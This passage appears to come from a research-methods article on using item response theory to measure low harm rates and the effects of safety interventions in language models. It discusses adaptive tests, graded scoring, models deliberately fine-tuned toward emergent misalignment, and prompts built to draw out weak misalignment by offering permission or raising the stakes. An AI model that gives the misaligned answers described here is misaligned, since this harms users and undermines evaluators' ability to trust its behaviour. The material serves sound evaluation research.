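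Items with different bands can locate a model, but a single item of this kind cannot, because a 50% success rate can occur at either edge of its band. In another of their examples, a model that is biased towards red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100, even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice when the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong bias does when the blue pot holds $200.

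The objection is weaker for a test that only counts harmful answers. A stronger propensity to comply with harmful requests should produce more harmful answers, so a curve that only rises is a reasonable description. But the model with the lowest propensity to comply is not necessarily the best one. In the refusal results from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, as strictness increases, models pass more of the items about harmful requests but fail more of the harmless ones that look harmful. Each type of item fits a one-sided curve, but a model has to stay within a limited range of strictness to do well on both.

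There is modest evidence that the two-sided model improves predictions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted whether models would answer individual questions correctly, using either the abilities each question required or those abilities plus the propensities. On a test where the right response was sometimes to admit that the question had no answer, adding propensities raised predictive accuracy from about 0.68 to 0.69, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks, propensities added 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark, and almost nothing when it had.

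Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They argue that in most uses of IRT on AI systems, difficulty just means that many systems failed an item, and ability just means that a system passed items others failed. Difficulty and ability are then defined in terms of each other, and neither identifies what makes an item hard. The estimates also change when researchers add or remove other systems, although a model's real propensity cannot depend on which others they tested. Spagliardi and colleagues accept part of this objection and warn that their item parameters describe a particular set of models.

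Voudouris is also a senior author of the study that calibrated eight benchmarks. The two positions are compatible because that study describes its factor names as summaries of patterns in the data, not necessarily validated constructs. The dependence on other models also matters less for testing an intervention than for describing a model in absolute terms. If researchers keep the item parameters fixed, shifting the scale's zero point moves the estimates before and after the intervention by the same amount.

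Voudouris and colleagues would tie the scale to task demands and incentives, which lie outside the answers themselves. They define a capability by how behaviour changes with the demands of a task, and a propensity by how it changes with incentives. To measure a propensity to give forbidden advice, researchers would vary how well the user justifies the request, how urgent it seems and whether the model appears to be under observation. They would set the strength of each incentive before testing any model, then measure how the rate of forbidden answers changes with that strength.

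Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to set the limits of each item's band according to a written rubric. The limits therefore don't depend on how other models answer, though they do depend on how well GPT-4.1 applies the rubric. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to a general set of propensities, so that results from different tests can be reported on the same scale.

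Incentives of known strength would give b a practical meaning for a weak model near the floor. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to plain requests but starts to comply when the user offers a mild justification. After an intervention, it might comply only when the justification is strong. The harm rate on plain requests would be zero both before and after, but the strength of justification at which the model complies half the time would have increased by an amount that researchers could state without reference to other models.

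## Designing tests that can tell weak models apart

The most informative prompts for a weak model are those on which it gives harmful answers some of the time. One way to find them is to vary the strength of an incentive. Researchers can also choose prompts to suit the model, score each answer in more detail, measure the model's answer probabilities directly, or start from a model that misbehaves more often. These methods can all make small changes easier to detect, but each has drawbacks.

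### Matching items to the model

The simplest way to fix a floor effect is to use items closer to the model's level. The table shows the standard error of the trait θ for three 50-item tests, all with a discrimination of 1.5.

| Difficulty of the items | Model at θ = −3 | Model at θ = −1.5 | Model at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| All at −3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Half at 0, half at −3 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

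The easy test measures a model at −3 most precisely, but the mixed test is safer when researchers don't know where the model falls on the scale or when an intervention could move it far.

If a harmful answer counts as a pass, an easy item is a prompt that gets harmful answers even from a model with a low propensity to give them. Stronger incentives make an item easier in this sense. A weak model also has to understand the item, so the wording should be short and plain. The prompt must still be harmful, so a request for dating-app tips would not qualify.

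Items that suit an early checkpoint are usually too easy for a large chat model. Researchers can still place both models on one scale by giving them different forms of a test that share some items, known as anchors. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 when estimated from weak models' answers to the easy form, and −2.0, −1.5 and −1.0 when estimated from stronger models' answers to the hard form. Each scale's zero point is arbitrary, so researchers can convert values from the easy form's scale to the hard form's by subtracting 2.5. If the anchors' difficulties were also more spread out on one scale, researchers would need to rescale the unit too.

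The accuracy of the link depends on how many anchors there are and how precisely their difficulties are estimated. If each estimated difficulty has a standard error of 0.3, the shift of 2.5 has a standard error of about 0.25 with three anchors and 0.1 with 20. This error affects comparisons between forms, but not a comparison of one model before and after an intervention on the same form. Both groups of models must also sometimes pass and sometimes fail the anchors, because otherwise the anchors' difficulties are unknown on one of the scales.

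### Very short tasks for early models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, faced a severe floor when they tried to compare models released between 2019 and 2025. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, and their scale is the time a task takes a skilled person. For each model they fit the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

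where t is the human time for a task and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The researchers' existing software and research tasks took people between 1 minute and about 30 hours. Models from before 2023 scored zero on all of them, so the results could not show how short those models' time horizons were. (GPT-2 could not read enough text at once to attempt the tasks, and the researchers assigned it zeros because the far more capable GPT-3 had also scored zero.) So they wrote 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and one of the files is named "credentials.txt". These tasks allowed them to place GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the scale.

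The short tasks don't seem to have distorted the overall trend much. The time horizon doubled about every 212 days when measured on all 170 tasks with models from 2019 onwards, and every 191 days when measured on only the longer tasks with models from 2023 onwards. Kwa and colleagues also wrote every short task before seeing any model's answers, so they could not favour tasks that gave a neat result.

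Success rates jump at the one-minute boundary between the two sets, which differ in more than task length. The short tasks used a simpler prompt, and METR staff timed themselves on them, while outside contractors supplied most of the times for the longer tasks. No task appears in both sets, so they can be linked only by assuming that human times are comparable across them. The curve also has no guessing parameter, although some of the short tasks are multiple choice, so lucky guesses may lengthen the weakest models' horizons.

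METR's current suite, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is larger and still includes short tasks, but its main problem is now the ceiling. Since May 2026 the page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated. Estimates depend heavily on statistical choices near the ceiling, as they do near the floor. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting the regularisation cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

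Human time is also only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a particular model. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a few tasks near a model's horizon therefore can't replace testing it on more tasks.

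### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses items while the model is taking it. The researchers first need a pool of items whose difficulty and discrimination they have estimated from other models. The procedure is then:

1. Start with a guess for θ, usually the average of those models.
2. Give the model the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Score the answer and estimate θ again, normally with a prior.
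4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose the pool has items at every half unit of difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5, and the prior for θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the model fails it, the estimate falls to −0.49 and the next item has a difficulty of −0.5. After a second failure the estimate is −0.87, and after a third it is −1.22. The prior slows the fall in the estimate, so a very weak model has to take several items before the test reaches its level. Starting from a lower initial estimate would help, but if the easiest item in the pool has a difficulty of −1, no selection rule can measure a model at −4 well.

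Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this method on models during training, when ability changes a great deal. They estimated item parameters from 102 other models, then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints of each of six models (2.8 to 65 billion parameters) on six benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. In a simulated training run on one benchmark, the most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end, so no small fixed set of items would have suited the whole run.

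With 50 items per benchmark, the adaptive scores were much less noisy than those from an earlier method of choosing items. Hofmann and colleagues measured noise by adding up the sizes of the score changes between successive checkpoints and dividing the total by the overall change, so a steadily rising score would give about 1. The adaptive method gave 6.5 and the earlier method 19.1. Adaptive scores also rose more consistently with training, with a rank correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.62. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the adaptive method produced less noise and higher validity than random selection with a fiftieth as many items. Validity here means how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that tests the same ability. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the higher validity to item response theory and the lower noise to the adaptive selection.

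The results for safety tests are more mixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones on three of their eight benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well as the adaptive method on five of the eight. Spagliardi and colleagues measured how closely models' ranks on a subset matched their ranks on the full benchmark. The table gives the rank correlations at the point where the adaptive method first reached 0.90, except for SafetyBench, where it never did.

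| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP biology | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, random selection had almost caught up with the adaptive method by 38 items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that only a few of the benchmark's items discriminate sharply. The adaptive method uses those first, but a larger random sample includes many of them too. The poor result on SafetyBench may come partly from calibration. Each run estimated the parameters of more than 11,000 items from only 19 models, so many of the items that seemed to discriminate best probably seemed that way by chance.

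The adaptive method was still ahead at 260 items on Anthropic Red Team, where most models score close to the safe end. This is the closest case to a floor in harm rates, and the result suggests that choosing items carefully matters more near a floor.

Ten items may be enough to rank models that differ widely, but they are too few to measure the effect of one intervention. Even if all ten have a discrimination of 1.5 and the model passes half of them, the standard error of θ is 0.42, and the standard error of a difference between two such tests is 0.60. The comparison would detect a one-unit change only about 40% of the time, even though a change that large would raise a harm rate from 50% to 82%. Larger tests can detect strong interventions. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to make models as cautious as possible on every item, the median change in θ was 1.69, and a 40-item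 test flagged 84% of those runs.

Two adaptive runs will usually use different items, so their results can't be compared prompt by prompt. For a before-and-after study, researchers can use one adaptive run to choose a fixed set of items, then collect new answers to those items from both versions of the model.

### Items chosen for the average model

A fixed subset is simpler to use than an adaptive test, but it can recreate the floor effect. One rule that Spagliardi and colleagues tried ranks items by their total information across all the calibration models. Suppose 90 of those models are at θ = 0 and 10 are at θ = −3. With a discrimination of 1.5, an item at difficulty 0 has a total of 50.9, and one at −3 has a total of 7.8. The rule would select every item at 0 before any at −3, and the resulting test would hardly measure the ten weak models.

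Another of their rules adds the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. After 20 items at difficulty 0, another at 0 would reduce the sum by 1.0, while an item at −3 would reduce it by 4.6, because the weak models still have large standard errors. On Anthropic Red Team, with 51 items, this rule reached a rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.68 for total information.

A third approach applies the same rule but takes items from each quarter of the difficulty range in turn. It did slightly better on Anthropic Red Team, at 0.89, but worse on SimpleSafety. None of these rules can help tell weak models apart if the calibration included no weak models, because item selection then gives no weight to separating them. Researchers who plan to test early checkpoints should include some in the calibration.

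### Graded scores

Scoring an answer as simply harmful or harmless discards any difference between a flat refusal and a nearly complete set of instructions. The graded response model uses several ordered categories instead. If an answer can score 0, 1, 2 or 3, the probability that it scores at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ))),

with a separate threshold bₖ for each step and the same discrimination a for all of them. The probability of exactly k is the probability of at least k minus that of at least k + 1.

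Suppose a is 1.5, the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2, and a weak model is at θ = −2. It will score 0 on 50% of answers, 1 on about 45%, 2 on 4.5% and 3 on 0.25%. If researchers count only a 3 as harmful, the model is at the floor, and each answer has an information value of 0.006. With all four categories, the value is 0.59. Nearly all the gain comes from the lowest threshold, since a yes-or-no score for "at least 1" would give 0.56. Extra categories therefore help measure a weak model only if at least one threshold is near its level, and dividing the most severe answers into finer grades would add almost nothing.

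Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) encountered a floor effect with human subjects in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading language models. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

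Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculate that with completion this rare, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result doesn't settle whether the models helped.

Hong and colleagues also divided four tasks, the three core ones and a measurement task, into 22 steps. The share of people who reached each step was higher in the group with language models for every step except the last one in DNA assembly. To combine the steps, they used a model closely related to the graded response model, with one threshold for each step and one effect of language model access for each task. The estimated probability that access helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the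 four tasks.

The count of 21 out of 22 overstates the strength of the evidence because the steps are far from 22 independent comparisons. Anyone who reaches the last step of a task has also reached the earlier ones, and the same people attempted all four tasks. The probabilities from the model are a better summary, and they provide moderate evidence.

The choice of steps matters too. Before the trial, the researchers set one milestone for each task. The table compares the rate of reaching each milestone with the rate of completing the full task. The completion rates for the last three tasks are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

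| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with language models | Completed, internet only | Completed, with language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing the virus | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

In virus production, 10 people in each group reached the milestone. The analysis of 22 steps replaced that milestone with a much easier version, on which the group with language models was ahead. More people with language models completed the task than reached its milestone, which should be impossible if the milestone comes first. The milestone measured something different from the final outcome, and the researchers had loosened the criteria for completion after the trial, though before they knew who was in which group. The steps on a graded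 scale need to come in order, and researchers should choose them before they see the results.

The combined estimate also relies on the strong assumption that language models have the same effect on every step. They may have helped people choose an approach and start work without helping them finish, as the results for DNA assembly suggest. If so, the estimate is a better measure of progress than of success. Someone who produces a virus is much more worrying than someone who only orders the right materials, so the completion rate still belongs in the report alongside the more sensitive measure.

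Partial credit can reveal a change in an AI agent that never finishes a harmful task, but early steps such as opening a web page may be harmless, and an agent's score can rise just because it has become more capable. METR's time horizons count each attempt as a success or a failure instead of giving partial credit. Kwa and colleagues note that on the hardest tasks, partial progress therefore usually scores zero.

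### Answer probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open model. If a model gives the harmful option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 2%, they can see this without drawing hundreds of samples. They can also see the probability fall to 1% after an intervention, even if the model would never have chosen that option in a short test.

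This removes the randomness of sampling but not the variation between prompts. Suppose an intervention lowers the logit of the harmful option by an average of 0.7 over 50 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 between prompts. The standard error of the average is 0.14, so the average change is five standard errors from zero. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in how often the model picks that option would take about 2,300 sampled responses before the intervention and as many after it.

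Nadaf's margin, which compares prewritten misaligned and aligned answers, extends the idea to whole sentences, but it did not reliably predict which kind of training would produce more misaligned answers. There are several reasons why probabilities and behaviour can come apart:

- A model that always gives its most probable answer behaves the same whether the harmful option has a probability of 2% or 30%.
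- A harmful idea can be worded in countless ways, so the probability of one prewritten answer can fall while the total probability of harmful answers rises.
- Many models now reason before they answer, and the probabilities before the reasoning may differ greatly from those after it.
- Weak models may give little probability to any of the options. If the harmful letter has 0.1% and the harmless one 0.3%, comparing only those two makes the model look 25% harmful, when it was mostly going to write something else.

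The last problem is easy to spot if researchers report the total probability of the valid options. To check for the others, researchers need to compare the probabilities with sampled answers on prompts where harmful answers are common enough to count. If an intervention changes the probabilities and the sampled rates in the same direction on those prompts, the probabilities are more credible on prompts where the rate is near zero. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that companies often do not provide answer probabilities for closed models. This is less of an obstacle for weak models, which tend to be open.

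### Models trained to misbehave more

Researchers can also avoid floor effects by changing the model. Studies of emergent misalignment began with models trained on insecure code. The most affected open model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for coding, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent, compared with 69% for the insecure-code model (67% in the body of their post).

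Testing an intervention takes far fewer responses when the baseline misalignment rate is higher. Detecting that a method halves the rate takes about 750 independent responses per arm when the rate starts at 6%, but only about 80 when it starts at 40%. The rise in coherence also helps, because the handling of incoherent answers can change the result less when there are fewer of them.

The approach also works on very small models, though less strongly. Turner and colleagues trained nine models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and found some misalignment in all of them. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 9% misalignment, and 95% of its answers were coherent. Gemma models were harder to misalign at any size.

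It is less clear that the new models show the same phenomenon more strongly. In the discussion below the post, one reader argued that the new training data is closer to the test, since both consist of requests for advice in plain English and insecure code resembles neither. On this view, the rate rose from 6% to 40% because bad behaviour spreads much more easily to prompts that resemble the training data. The reply was that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to suggesting murder is still a large jump. Both points are reasonable, but the two figures also come from different base models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

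For testing interventions, the cause of the misalignment may matter more than how far it has spread. Turner and colleagues produced misalignment rates of 9.5% to 21.5% by training a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change their fine-tuning method allows. An intervention could remove this misalignment by undoing that one small change, yet do nothing for an ordinary model's occasional harmful answers, which probably have many causes. Success on a model trained to misbehave is a good reason to try a method on ordinary models, but it does not show how well the method will work there.

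One way to narrow the gap is to train several versions with different amounts of harmful data. If an intervention changes the logit by about the same amount at baselines of 40%, 20% and 10%, a similar change at 2% is more plausible. If the effect shrinks as the baseline falls, extrapolating to an ordinary model would be risky.

### Prompts that reveal weak misalignment

A small exploratory experiment in 2026 used versions of this kind to look for more sensitive prompts. The researcher trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the medical advice was bad. On an original set of about 400 open-ended questions, judge models flagged a meaningful share of answers only when all of the advice was bad. The models' internal activations changed at much lower proportions. With 5% bad advice, they were already 28% as far from the activations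 of a model trained on good advice as they were with 100%.

The researcher then had an AI agent rewrite the prompts repeatedly and keep the changes that exposed misalignment at lower doses. The best prompts offered a choice between specific options, raised the stakes, gave the model some permission to relax its standards, or mentioned a safeguard that seemed to make a risky choice acceptable. With these prompts, the judges began to flag answers at 50% bad advice.

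The search improved the prompts modestly. For each prompt, it recorded the lowest dose at which two judges both scored the answer clearly worse than the answer of a model trained on good advice. This dose averaged about 91% at the start and about 76% in the best round, though that round was probably lucky to some extent. The average over its group of rounds was about 81%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, an existing set of questions about deception still detected more misalignment than the new prompts.

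The change in activations shows that a model can change internally while its harm rate stays flat, which is a good reason to look for a more sensitive behavioural test. It does not prove that the judges missed anything dangerous, because training on any new material changes a model's activations, and a 28% shift in activations need not mean 28% of the harm.

Prompts that give a model permission to take risks may also measure how easily it accepts permission, which is only part of what researchers want to know about its ordinary behaviour. Before relying on such prompts, researchers could check that they rank several models in a similar order to plain requests, using models whose harm rates on plain requests are high enough to measure. They should also test the prompts on models that were not used in the search for these prompts.

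### A design for a model near 2%

Suppose researchers expect a small open model to give harmful answers to about 2% of plain requests, and want to know whether an intervention halves the odds. A workable design would be:

1. Write 400 short and clearly harmful prompts, with incentives of varying strength. Pair each with a harmless task that needs the same skills.
2. Run the untreated model ten times on every prompt. Keep 120 prompts to which it gives harmful answers between 10% and 90% of the time, and whose harmless task it can do. Set these pilot answers aside.
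3. Collect four new answers to each of the 120 prompts from the untreated model, the treated model and a copy with a small dose of harmful training. Then run the untreated model again.
4. Score refusals, partial help, full help and incoherent answers separately, and have a person check a sample of each. Record answer probabilities as a secondary measure.
5. Give the untreated and treated models 1,000 plain prompts as well, and report the counts with their intervals.

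If the untreated model gives harmful answers to 30% of the chosen prompts, halving the odds of a harmful answer would lower the rate to 17.6%. Detecting that drop takes about 185 independent answers from each version. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 480 answers from each version provide about as much information as 190 independent ones. A test on the 1,000 plain prompts would detect a halving of the odds less than half the time, so those prompts are mainly useful for estimating the rate that ordinary users would see.

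The pilot alone takes 4,000 responses, almost as many as the 4,600 needed to compare the two models on plain prompts. The design therefore saves effort mainly when researchers test several interventions on the same model. If too few prompts qualify in the pilot, researchers can strengthen the incentives or use a version of the model trained to misbehave.

The extra runs in step 3 show whether the test can detect a known harm and how much its results vary by chance. If the intervention works only on prompts with strong incentives, the researchers should limit their claim to those prompts and also report the rate on plain requests.

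## Did the intervention change the model or the way the test works?

Suppose a test has 100 harmful prompts, and a model gives a harmful answer to each of them 10% of the time. Twenty of the prompts contain an obvious keyword such as "bomb" or "malware". Training then teaches the model to refuse any prompt with such a word and changes nothing else. The harm rate falls to 0% on the 20 keyword prompts and stays at 10% on the other 80, so the overall rate falls from 10% to 8%.

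The total moved by −0.25 logits because the model became completely safe on a fifth of the test prompts and no safer on the rest. A slight improvement on every prompt could produce the same change, but in this case users who avoid the keywords will get as many harmful answers as before.

### Measurement invariance

A change in the overall score reflects a change in a single trait only if the test has measurement invariance, which means its items relate to the latent trait in the same way before and after the intervention. In IRT terms, each item's difficulty and discrimination stay the same, and only the model's θ changes. An item that violates this condition has differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that models with the same θ have different chances of passing it before and after the intervention. In this section's own examples, a harmful answer counts as a pass.

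Two groups of models can differ in average score without differential item functioning (DIF). Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench prompts, using data from the public leaderboard HELM Safety. Closed models had an average safety score of 0.78 and open ones 0.51, but when the researchers compared closed and open models of similar overall safety, they found no prompt on which the two groups clearly differed.

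The same check flagged 13 prompts on which OpenAI and Anthropic models of similar overall safety behaved differently. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside longer passages and requests for copyrighted text. When the researchers matched models on their safety within each type, only one prompt was still flagged, possibly because the overall score had combined different strengths. But Stewart and colleagues warn that matching within a type can also hide a real difference. In the keyword example, matching models on their keyword scores would make the keyword prompts look normal, because those scores would already include the whole effect. The researchers also had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models.

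A search for DIF therefore needs anchors, items that researchers assume work the same way in both conditions. If the 80 ordinary prompts are the anchors, θ has not changed and the 20 keyword prompts function differently. If the keyword prompts are the anchors, θ has fallen sharply and the other 80 prompts now elicit far more harm than expected from a model at that level. Both descriptions fit the answers equally well, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them, such as knowledge of what was in the training data.

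### Why a low baseline hides the difference

At low harm rates, researchers learn little from comparing the keyword prompts with the rest because there are few harmful answers to compare. Suppose the trained model answers each prompt once. If the training worked only on keywords, the 20 keyword prompts will produce no harmful answers. The table shows how often they would also produce none if the training had instead cut the harm rate by a fifth on every prompt.

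| Harm rate before | Harm rate after a general cut of one fifth | Chance of no harmful answers to the 20 keyword prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 8% | 19% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 72% |

At a baseline of 50%, one run is enough to tell the local explanation from the general one. At 10%, getting no harmful answers on the keyword prompts is only about five times as likely under the local explanation as under the general one, and at 2% it is 1.4 times as likely. The other 80 prompts hardly help, since at the 10% baseline they would give 8 harmful answers on average under the local explanation and 6.4 under the general one.

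Collecting more answers solves the problem, but the number needed rises as the baseline falls. Ruling out the general explanation at the usual 5% level takes about 36 independent answers to keyword prompts when the baseline is 10%, and about 186 when it is 2%. The researchers also have to define the keyword group before they look at the results, because with only about 8 harmful answers to 100 prompts, anyone can find 20 prompts that produced none.

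### A model with separate effects for each item

An explanatory IRT model estimates the effect of an intervention directly from the answers to individual items. In a form that suits the keyword example, it is

logit P = θ − bᵢ + T × (β + γSᵢ + ζᵢ).

T is 1 for a treated model and 0 for an untreated one, and Sᵢ is 1 if prompt i contains a keyword. β is the average effect on prompts without a keyword, γ is the extra effect on prompts with one, and ζᵢ is any remaining difference specific to prompt i. The statistical model assumes the ζᵢ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and estimates their standard deviation, σ.

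Suppose the training lowers the logit by 3 on the keyword prompts, which takes them from 10% to about 0.5%. (A fall to exactly zero would be infinite in logits.) A model without the keyword term would estimate an average effect of −0.6, with a σ of 1.2, although no prompt changed by that amount. A model with the keyword term would correctly estimate a β of 0, a γ of −3 and a σ of 0.

Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, show how uneven effects limit precision. If V is the squared standard error from an analysis that assumes the same effect on every item, and I is the number of items, the standard error of the average effect is really

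√(V + σ²/I).

Adding test-takers shrinks V but doesn't change the second part, so beyond some point only adding items reduces the standard error further. With a σ of 1.2, the standard error cannot fall below 0.27 on a 20-item test or 0.12 on a 100-item test. This limit applies when researchers want to draw conclusions about prompts beyond the ones they used, as they nearly always do in safety work.

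The formula also offers a quick way to check published results. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, which looks secure. On a 20-item test, a σ of 0.52 would be enough to make that effect non-significant.

A prediction interval for the effect on a new item is even wider, because it includes the spread between items as well as the error in the average. In the keyword example without the keyword term, if the standard error were 0.2, the interval would run from about −3.0 to +1.8. This range wrongly implies that the training makes results worse on some prompts, because the interval assumes that effects are normally distributed when they fall into two clusters.

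### How many answers and models

Estimating the effect on a single prompt takes many answers near the floor. For a modest effect, a standard error of 0.5 logits requires about 90 answers to that prompt before the intervention and 90 after it if the baseline is 10%, and about 410 each time if it is 2%. The keyword term, γ, needs far fewer answers per prompt because it is estimated from all the prompts together. With 20 keyword prompts and 80 others, the same precision takes about 6 answers per prompt each time at 10% and 26 at 2%, if answers are independent. With fewer answers than this, software may well report a σ of zero even if the effect varied between prompts.

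A study with one treated and one untreated model can show what happened to the treated model, but not how much the effect varies between training runs. If repeated runs of the same training have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, this variation adds a standard error of 0.42 logits to a comparison of one run with one run, and 0.19 with five runs on each side. System prompts and filters are easier to study in this respect because researchers can apply the same one to dozens of existing models.

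Human trials are much larger. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, simulated trials with 300 to 1,000 patients and 8 to 20 items. Ignoring differences between items made standard errors up to 50% too small, but it did not bias the average effect in earlier simulations that they cite.

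Differences in the effect between test-takers can be more damaging. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) simulated an intervention with an average effect of 2 and analysed the results with an IRT model that assumed the same effect on everyone. When the effect varied even mildly from person to person, the estimates were substantially biased. Reporting the raw rates alongside the IRT estimate guards against relying on a model whose assumptions fail.

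### Lessons from schools and clinics

Education researchers have good reasons to expect an intervention to affect some test questions more than others. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues give the example of a course on fractions followed by a test of all fifth-grade mathematics, where scores may improve only on the fractions questions. Teaching pupils to eliminate wrong options also makes multiple-choice questions easier, but without teaching any mathematics. The fractions course produces a real but narrow gain, while teaching elimination changes the way the test works, although the item effects alone may look much the same in both cases.

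They analysed 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials, with 5.8 million answers in total. In the most extreme dataset, allowing for uneven effects made the standard error more than four times as large. The effects were much more uneven in some trials than in others. In one trial, a mask-wearing policy had similar effects on all the COVID-19 symptoms, as one would expect if masks prevent infections. In a vocabulary trial, the effect on one word was far larger than on the rest, perhaps because the lessons had emphasised it.

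The average effect can also be about zero even when an intervention affects individual items. In *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix found this for a reading programme with about 8,000 third-graders.

An intervention that affects some prompts more than others can also seem to work better on some models than on others. Suppose half of a test's prompts easily elicit harmful responses and half do not, and training lowers the logit of a harmful response by 1 only on the easy half.

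| Model | Easy prompts before | Hard prompts | Total before | Total after | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low propensity | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 2.5% | −0.83 |
| High propensity | 95% | 63% | 79% | 75% | −0.21 |

The training seems about four times as strong on the first model, although it had exactly the same effect on every prompt in both models. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues prove in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* that total scores cannot distinguish this situation from one in which a treatment really works better on some test-takers. In a trial of a second-grade reading programme, item-level data showed that the effect depended on how easy the questions were, although it had seemed to depend on how well children could already read.

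### Languages as a test case

Translation raises the same question as an intervention, because a prompt may become harder in another language for every model or only because of its wording. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, ten times each. Its IRT model has one term for the overall effect of each language and another for each prompt in each language. Replacing "language" with "intervention" would give nearly the model above.

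Some of the largest prompt effects came from translation errors in the test. One translation turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm it, so a helpful answer was no longer evidence about safety. Overall, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt effects.

Zhang and colleagues excluded prompts that models answered safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, then chose as anchors the 40 that behaved most alike across languages. With the same exclusion, an older selection method found no anchors. Without it, that method's anchors covered too narrow a range of difficulty, and the estimated language and prompt effects became almost impossible to separate (a correlation of 0.94). A traditional DIF test gave no result for about 32% of prompt-language combinations because some of the groups it compared were empty or nearly empty.

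They also simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted. The table shows how many of the chosen anchors had shifted when all the shifts went in the same direction.

| Share of prompts that shifted | Share of chosen anchors that had shifted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 40% | 34% |
| 50% | 60% |

A safety intervention is likely to resemble this simulation, because it should push most of the prompts it affects in the same direction. If it affects half the prompts, choosing anchors by their behaviour is worse than choosing them at random, so researchers would do better to choose them by content before the experiment.

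Discrimination may be especially unreliable across conditions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted IRT models to 102 language models' answers to mathematics problems in 11 languages. On a scale where 1 means all languages rank the problems identically, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. This result is a reason to check conclusions with a one-parameter IRT model, although retraining a model differs from translating a test.

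### Improbable patterns of answers

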